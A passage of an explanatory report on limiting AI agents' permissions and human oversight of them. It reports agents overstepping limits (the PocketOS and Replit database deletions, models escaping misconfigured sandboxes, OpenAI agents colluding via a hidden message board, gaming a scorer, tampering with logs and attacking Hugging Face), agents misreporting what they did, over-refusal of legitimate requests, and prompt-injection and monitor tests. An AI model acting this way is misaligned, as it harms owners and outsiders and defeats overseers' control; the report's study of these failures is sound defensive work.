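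For that test, Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, on 500 of the tasks and had it choose permissions for the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, and with a simple method based on word counts. RoBERTa and Haiku needed a higher level of confidence to grant a dangerous permission than a harmless one.

| Method | Over-grant rate | Under-grant rate |
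| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |

Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for using such a system in a company. The under-grant rate had to be below 10%, and the share of each permission's grants that were correct (its precision) had to average at least 90% across permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa reached an average precision of 94% but under-granted on 27% of tasks. At its loosest, Haiku under-granted on 10%, with an average precision of about 70%. The test also had only 100 tasks, so RoBERTa's 21% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

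Noyan's results are more encouraging on how much access was removed. Department roles removed 27.9% of the access that agents would have had with all 15 permissions, and roles combined with RoBERTa removed 84.4%. These percentages count the most dangerous permissions three times as heavily as the least dangerous. On average, an agent held between 11 and 12 permissions under its role and between 2 and 3 under the combined system. However, the 84.4% includes needed permissions that the combined system wrongly withheld, and it under-granted on 23% of tasks.

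The combined system grants a permission only if both the role and the classifier allow it, so the agent never gets more than its role would have given it. But if a company assigned 500 tasks a day, a 23% under-grant rate would stall 115 of them. Supplying the missing permissions, at three minutes each, would take someone nearly six hours a day. Companies settled for roles to avoid requests like these.

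Noyan thinks a better classifier wouldn't help much, because the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database, for example, covers both harmless queries and very sensitive ones, and it accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's unneeded grants. Splitting it in two would let the company grant the harmless part freely. Failures to grant a needed permission are harder to fix because they were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

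Fixed rules also blocked legitimate work. Noyan added rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. The rules had no effect when RoBERTa chose the permissions. When Noyan applied them to the roles alone, they blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks, although none of the 28 needed both permissions. The department's role included both, so the rule removed web requests from every task.

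### Tasks that change along the way

Noyan's classifier reads a task once, before the agent starts, so it misses needs that the agent discovers only while investigating a fault. Noyan acknowledges this limit, but the evaluation doesn't measure how often it matters.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting the agent's permissions grow and shrink during the task, which they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner has set. In their example, a loan lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the price before it chooses. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

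cost = s × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each w is the weight of one borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to combining Willison's three conditions (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out). It is 1.5 if one condition is present and 3 if two are. The system refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget remains.

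Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already seen public issues, which count as untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository can be used to send data out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge. An agent that reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for another six, uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The first plan also shortens the agent's write access from 20 minutes to 6.

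In the paper's simulation of an attack, a hidden instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another so that it can publish their contents. The agent gets access to eight before it can't afford the next, and the system blocks it from publishing anything. All of these figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. They present it as a proposal and leave open whether agents would respond to the prices.

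### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

An agent that holds several permissions may use a more powerful one than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of 544 scenarios, as cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

Each scenario in the study gave a model six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task. Three were ordinary, and three had wider access or skipped safeguards. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model could use the normal HR form or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The study counted a model as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

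Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's 53 cases came after errors. It chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Three had rates above 30%. Some rates differed sharply from the original, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 55.9% to 12.9%, so the figure for any one model is unreliable. The effect of tool failures was clearer, at least for the two small Qwen models in the rerun. They used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios when nothing failed, but turned to one too early in 57% to 63% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

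The rerun also tested a simplified version of visible prices. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, and separately tried an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. The largest improvement in tasks finished safely was for Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without a powerful tool |
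| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the model's use of powerful tools. It tried each ordinary tool once before switching to a powerful one, although a second try would have worked. Labels and an instruction take little effort to add, so a company might as well use both, but even with both, the model finished only about half of the tasks safely.

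Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks with no extra guidance. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A company may well prefer that to an agent that bypasses the HR system, but someone still has to complete the unfinished tasks.

Training can help too. Yang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% by training it to stay with ordinary tools. But when they trained another model to refuse harmful requests in general, its rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a small model trained on 1,500 synthetic tasks. In the best of three training runs, the share of its attempts that succeeded without excess access rose from 64% to 98%. The other two runs reached only about 86% on a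 smaller test.

### When there is no single right answer

These tests all assume that somebody knows the smallest set of permissions or tools a task requires. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this assumption against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. One grant is smaller than another if it allows only part of what the other allows. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of the Microsoft ones, there was no single smallest grant, because several were sufficient and none of them could be made smaller without becoming insufficient.

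More than one permission is enough to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Another allows 565 operations, but only 61 of them change anything. A company worried about leaks might prefer the first, while one worried about damage might prefer the second. A benchmark that labels only one of them correct would count the other as granting too much access, even though it may suit the company better.

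Xu also had six frontier models choose among grants for 285 of the Microsoft tasks. The models avoided needlessly large grants in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, so current models seem to handle the simple version of the problem well. But in 22.1% of decisions they chose a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often the problem would arise in a company's own work.

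Permissions are harder to fit to vague requests. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models without telling them to use the least access. According to Tu and Tu, it found that over-privilege increased when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience. Employees often write such requests, and if someone asks an agent to "sort out the Henderson account", a classifier has little to go on. It could ask what the person means. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests this by pairing vague tasks with precise versions. The system is expected to ask for permission on the vague version and let the agent proceed on the precise one.

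An attacker may also write part of the request. Noyan tested only legitimate tasks and warns that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". At worst, the agent would then get all the permissions its role allows, as it would have without the classifier.

Making a system stricter about suspicious requests can also make it refuse good ones. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests, one they should carry out and one they should refuse. In one group of prompt injection tests, models with full information about who had authorised what refused 91.8% of the bad requests but carried out only 53.8% of the good ones. Some of those failures came from the test's five-turn limit, so the models probably refused fewer than the remaining 46.2% of good requests.

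### A trial that would settle it

None of these experiments took place in a working company, so they don't show how long employees would wait for missing permissions or how often the system would wrongly refuse them. Based on published speeds for similar models, Noyan expects the classifier to add a second or less of delay, but the wait for a person to correct its mistakes is likely to matter far more.

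A company could start with what Noyan calls observe-only mode. Agents would keep their role permissions for about a month, and the software would log each time an agent used a permission that the classifier would have withheld. This wouldn't interrupt any work. Employees who know the job would then judge whether the agent had needed each permission. The log alone would exaggerate the under-grant rate, because agents sometimes use a powerful tool when an ordinary one would do.

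The company would then randomly assign real tasks either to role permissions or to role permissions narrowed by the classifier. Both groups would use the same agents and the same procedure for requesting more access. The company would compare:

- the share of tasks finished, and the time from assignment to completion, including waits
- the number of wrongful refusals, and the staff time spent correcting them
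- the unneeded permissions agents held, weighted by risk and by how long they held them
- the harm that agents could have done after reading hidden instructions planted by the company's own testers

The trial needs planted instructions because real attacks are too rare to allow a comparison between the groups. A mid-sized company could run the rest of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completed tasks from 90% to 85%, it would need about 700 tasks in each group, or more if tasks from the same team tend to succeed or fail together. The classifier should also be tested on tasks from at least one department that was not in its training data, since Noyan's may have learned patterns specific to TechCorp's six departments rather than how to classify tasks in general.

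Task-level permissions would be worth adopting if agents finished nearly as much work, without long waits, and the planted instructions could do much less harm. The trial could also fail if employees got tired of stalled tasks and approved every request for more access. The agents would then have roughly their old role permissions, and their tasks would take longer.

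## Whether agents stay within their limits

Even when a company fits permissions well to a task, it needs to know whether the agent will keep to them. That depends heavily on how the company sets the limits. A limit can be an instruction in the agent's prompt or in a file of project rules, such as "never delete anything without asking". The model reads the instruction as part of its input and usually follows it, but nothing stops it from doing otherwise. Alternatively, software outside the model can enforce the limit, for example when a database rejects delete commands from the agent's account.

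Users can easily mistake an instruction for an enforced limit. A "code freeze", for example, may be only a sentence in the prompt, with no technical control that blocks changes to the code.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). Some coverage gives the wrong day, but Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, also dates it to 24 April.

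The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for the token it needed to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, and so, as far as PocketOS could see, were its backups.

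PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach its services. Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. He says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

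Railway's API also deleted volumes immediately. Its dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, had given users 48 hours to restore a deleted volume since Railway (2025) announced the feature the previous August. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The customer described the deletion as their own mistake, so the same kind of loss could happen without an agent.

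PocketOS did have written limits. Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own. One rule that the agent later quoted forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so read literally, the rule didn't cover a storage volume at a hosting company. Most engineers would see that deleting a database is worse than anything the rule mentions, and Crane considers the rule broken. But whoever writes such a rule has to anticipate the dangerous actions, and this author seems to have been thinking about code.

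Almost no enforced limits restricted the agent. Railway required a valid token, which the agent had. The task set a boundary between staging and production, but the token worked in both. Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production, though it is unclear whether any of them applied to this request. Crane also cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced Plan Mode. Users had good reason to think this mode was enforced, because it is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

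At first Railway couldn't tell PocketOS whether the data was recoverable. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

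The recovery seems to have been complete. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the restoration "apparently" full. Railway says it keeps disaster backups at another site and that the customer's ordinary backups had only looked unavailable on screen. Its statements don't make clear which of these it used for the recovery.

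Several single changes would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the token out of files the agent can read | PocketOS | Prevents the deletion, unless the agent finds another credential |
| Use a token that works only in staging | PocketOS | Prevents it, but the token couldn't manage production domains |
| Offer a token that can only change domains | Railway | Prevents it |
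| Hold destructive commands for a person's approval | PocketOS or Cursor | Prevents it if the person checks which volume the command names |
| Delay deletions through the API by 48 hours | Railway | Turns a two-day crisis into a short outage |
| Keep a daily backup with another company | PocketOS | Limits the loss to about a day of data |
| Write a broader rule against deletion | PocketOS | Makes it less likely, by an unknown amount |

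Railway's point about narrower tokens is weaker than it looks. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, an ordinary token can be limited to one workspace or environment, such as staging or production, but not to one type of operation. If the domains belonged to production services, as they probably did, PocketOS would have needed a production token. The documentation mentions no restriction that would stop such a token from deleting a production volume. Railway did have scoped tokens, contrary to Crane's claim, but Crane is right that there was no obvious way to grant only the permission this job needed.

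Railway made the fifth change within a week. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that customers could undo volume deletions through the API for 48 hours. This covers deletions by people and scripts as well as agents, and it works even if nobody understands why the agent went wrong. It does not cover wiping a volume, according to a reply in another support thread, *Production Data Loss* (2026), to a customer who asked for help after replacing a production volume on 7 May.

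### Replit's code freeze and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions, deleted a customer's production database during a declared code freeze. The database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything, but it kept changing code before it deleted the database.

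The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit's design gave users no way to enforce it. SaaStr also hadn't realised that its test and live versions shared a database, so an agent doing development work had production access the whole time. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he tried anyway and recovered it (Fortune, 2025).

Replit's main remedy was to separate development and production databases automatically. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement quoted by The Stack that the company had started doing this to prevent such deletions "categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes now go to the development database until a developer moves them into production by hand. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation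 about it, and began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without touching code. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that a planning mode is a real freeze, since the agent can change code again as soon as the user leaves it.

The deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills, became public in March 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. According to Fortune (2026), a small set-up mistake on a new laptop meant that the automation software couldn't distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that the agent ran the command that wiped the course platform. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

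The agent doesn't seem to have broken any rule in this case. Grigorev had let it make the changes from start to finish, and he accepts responsibility for the result in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The interview also argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block each dangerous command. That fits the PocketOS case too, where a list of forbidden commands would have worked only if it included that particular request to Railway.

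### Incidents inside AI companies

AI developers run agents in riskier conditions than their customers do. They test models before adding the usual safeguards, and in some tests they ask the model to attack computer systems. So their incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave, but are more useful for judging how well enforced limits hold against very capable agents.

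In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had got into real systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. But Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The network should have been closed to enforce that limit, and people had failed to close it.

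Anthropic then checked its other evaluations. Where these used its own sandbox tooling (software that confines an agent to a closed environment), it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It did find sandboxes that staff had misconfigured and models that exploited the mistakes, but none of these cases led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic was reviewing its own systems, but its findings suggest that errors in setting up a barrier are a more common problem than agents defeating a sound one.

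A second disclosure covered more ordinary behaviour. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

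In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune reported in October that the police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has more experience monitoring Claude than any customer does, so a company that deploys an agent with web access should expect some of the agent's actions to go unnoticed for weeks, particularly when they harm someone outside the company.

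In OpenAI's incidents in the same month, agents got past enforced limits. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted.

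OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes to keep them apart. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* in November, OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

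These incidents are stronger evidence than the PocketOS deletion that access control isn't enough. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and the company could have moved it. OpenAI's agents found ways to do things they had no permission to do. They were being tested on finding software flaws, and more than a thousand agents took part. Both facts matter, because an agent that rebuilds database indexes has a different task and usually works alone. But vendors go on to sell models with the same skills, so a company shouldn't assume that a barrier that stopped last year's agent will stop the next one.

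In many of these cases, the trouble started when something blocked the agent. In PocketOS's staging environment, a credential didn't match. At Replit, the agent got empty results from the database, and Claude ran into restrictions on websites. Similarly, in experiments with simulated tools, some models turned to a more powerful tool when the ordinary ones failed.

That is a problem for task-level permissions. The more closely a company fits an agent's permissions to its task, the more often the agent will lack one it needs, and each refusal may prompt it to look for another route. Before narrowing permissions, a company should remove any credentials the agent might find. It should also give the agent an easy way to ask for more permissions.

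### What an agent's explanation can establish

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given, while Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked.

People quoted these answers widely, but an agent generates such an answer only when asked to explain itself. When a conversation contains a list of safety rules, a disaster and a demand for an explanation, an apology that goes through the rules one by one is a plausible continuation. The agent can read the record of the session, so it may be right about what it did. PocketOS could check the log, for example, to see whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before sending the request. The answer is much weaker evidence of why the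 agent acted. A person might say "I guessed" or "I panicked" after such a mistake, but an agent's use of these words doesn't show that anything similar happened inside the model.

Agents can also be wrong about what happened. Replit's agent said that recovery was impossible when it wasn't, and Railway's own agent may have reported a deletion that never happened. In May 2026 a Railway customer wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that the agent had said it had erased a volume and created a new one. Railway's automated reply said that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as discarded and that neither had taken effect.

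A better way to find out why an agent did something is to run it again from the same point with one detail changed. Anthropic did this after its cybersecurity incidents, and the results show that Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain the incidents. When Anthropic edited the record of a session to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Anthropic maintains that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

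Someone with the full record of PocketOS's session could test it the same way, by rebuilding the staging environment with fake data and starting the agent a hundred times from the credential mismatch. Half of the runs could include a rule that forbids all deletions, not only those made through git. If the agent went looking for a token in 30 runs without the broader rule and in 2 with it, that would be much better evidence than the agent's confession of what caused the behavior and whether better instructions are worth writing.

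Establishing an agent's motives takes work, even with good records. Early on, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal benchmark solutions, as OpenAI had reported. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. A company that responded to the first account by protecting only its answer keys would have left its scoring details, the agents' apparent main target, unprotected.

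### How often it happens

All of these cases became public through customer complaints, company disclosures or journalists' reports, and each of these sources is incomplete.

Crane had lost data, contacted lawyers and had reason to blame his suppliers. Railway admits faults in its reply, but it also promotes its own agent and connection service as safer ways to work. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. AI companies choose what to disclose about themselves and when, and they have an interest in calling the impact minimal.

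Most deletions probably never become public. Someone who quickly restores a test database after an agent wipes it has little reason to post about it. Crane's post got more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin already had a large audience before the deletion. A hospital or a bank with the same problem would have good reasons to keep quiet.

Incident databases have the same gaps because they depend on published reports. The AI Incident Database based its PocketOS entry on three reports and its SaaStr entry on five. These entries are numbered 1469 and 1152, so the database added roughly 300 incidents of every kind in the nine months between them. That may reflect more failures, more use of AI or more press interest, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

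Entries can also go out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from an incident monitor that labels its summaries as AI-generated, records "significant data loss". That was true on the Saturday, but Railway had restored the data by the Sunday evening. A researcher who added up losses from such entries would include data that was later recovered.

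The largest gap is the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the press reports three serious deletions in a year, and companies' agents work a total of 30 million days in production. If the press reports one deletion in 100, there were 300, or one in every 100,000 days of work. If it reports one in 10,000, there were 30,000, or one in every 1,000 days. In the earlier example, permission to delete records was worth granting only if the agent went wrong on fewer than one day in 5,000. The first rate meets that threshold and the second doesn't, so the three press reports alone can't establish whether the permission is worth granting.

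Anthropic has published some of the missing figures for its own systems. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs for its July disclosure and later scanned 481 million transcripts. Serious incidents were evidently a tiny fraction of each total. But the scan covered Anthropic's activity, and neither figure is a count of runs in which a customer's agent held a customer's credentials.

Anthropic's monitoring found that its model Claude Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, according to hugobowne's notes in *Reckless Agentic Behavior* on the model's documentation. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If a task takes 200 completions and they are independent, the chance of at least one circumvention could be as high as 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Most circumventions are probably trivial, but a company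 that runs 500 such tasks a day could still see as many as ten a day on average.

The same notes suggest that models are improving. They compare how often two models behaved destructively in coding sessions when the tester had supplied the beginning of the model's output. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, did so in 40% to 48% of these tests, and Mythos Preview in 18% to 25%. These aren't rates for normal work, because the set-up steers the model towards destructive behaviour. The fall of about half is still encouraging, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

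METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This would help explain why agents exceed their limits. To show how often they do, companies would also have to publish how many tasks their agents complete without incident. This would take little effort, but few companies seem eager to do it.

Enforced limits can help a company that deploys an agent collect some of this evidence itself. When a database blocks a command, it can also log the attempt, so the company learns that its agent tried to delete something it shouldn't have, without losing any data. Twenty blocked attempts a month would be a clear warning. If the only limit is an instruction, the company may not find out that the agent has ignored it until something is missing.

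## Whether people can approve, trace, stop and undo what agents do

Instructions and enforced limits can both fail, so a company also needs people who can approve or refuse an action beforehand, trace who or what was behind it, stop an agent that is still working, and undo the damage. Approval is the most common of these safeguards, but it seems to work badly when people have to give it often.

### How people answer approval requests

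Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, cited by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, was 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if nearly all requests are sound, a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more critically. (They may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it is dangerous.)

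People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, summarised in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences, according to the study's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

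Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend not to report their own carelessness.

To measure how often reviewers miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Six testers caught a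 command that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. An engineer looking after a company's own production database would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

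Reviewers did better in two studies by academic or independent researchers, though in easier conditions. In one of them, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and people blocked 59.6% of those on average.

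Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the wording of a request matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, in one of four formats:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
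| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance, but the other information clearly seems to help. In the study's main example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The short description looks harmless because it leaves out that the agent built the file from raw invoice data that the user had said not to send.

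Uninformative approval requests also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of those 105, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, and in 80, users had let the agent act without asking.

### Approving every step or only irreversible ones

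Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Its reviewer would see one harmful request every five working days. The reviewer would have far less reason to stay alert than reviewers had in the experiments by Yan or Hossain and colleagues, where harmful requests were common. At 33 seconds each, the reviews would also take 110 minutes a day.

The company could instead ask for approval only when an action is irreversible. Suppose that 10 of the 200 daily requests are irreversible, and that these include half of the harmful ones. Over 250 working days, the agent would make 50 harmful requests, 25 of each kind. If the reviewer has an hour a day, the two policies compare as follows:

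| | Approve every step | Approve only irreversible steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to review each day | 200 | 10 |
| Harmful share of those requests | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Time available for each | 18 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Harmful requests the reviewer catches (assumed) | 13.6% | 50% |
| Irreversible mistakes a year | about 22 | about 12 |
| Reversible mistakes a year | about 22 | 25 |

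The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment and the 50% is a guess. With these numbers, the narrower policy prevents more irreversible mistakes if the extra time raises the catch rate at all, but the company has to repair three or four more reversible mistakes a year.

Yan's experiment shows that fewer requests don't automatically make people more careful. Another 35 people first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They then saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Yan recruited some of these people later, without random assignment, so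 the comparison isn't perfect. It still suggests that a company should give reviewers better information as well as fewer requests.

Somebody also has to decide which actions need approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed only moderately on how risky 125 agent actions were. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say the system's designers or operators should make this decision, never the agent. Their examples of actions that need approval include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Salerno and colleagues suggest each approval request should show whether the company can reverse the action, and how.

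A refusal is useful only if the software enforces it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents. No framework fully guaranteed that stopping a run would stop its effects. Pausing for approval didn't always pause everything the agent had started, so an email could go out before the person had decided. This problem didn't appear in more ordinary test tasks, where models made changes one at a time. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change.

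### Why a log can name the wrong person

When an agent uses an engineer's credential, its actions appear in the logs as the engineer's. As *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, this applies to every downstream system, so an engineer could be blamed for an agent's mistake or could blame an agent for their own.

Giving the agent its own identity solves only part of this problem, because the log may then show which agent acted but not which person assigned the task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which fetches sensitive data using an outside tool. The log shows the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task. Tallam explains that access-control systems typically keep only the most recent caller in such a chain. Surapani and colleagues call the result an attribution gap, in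 which every request carries a valid identity but nobody can connect it to a task that a person authorised.

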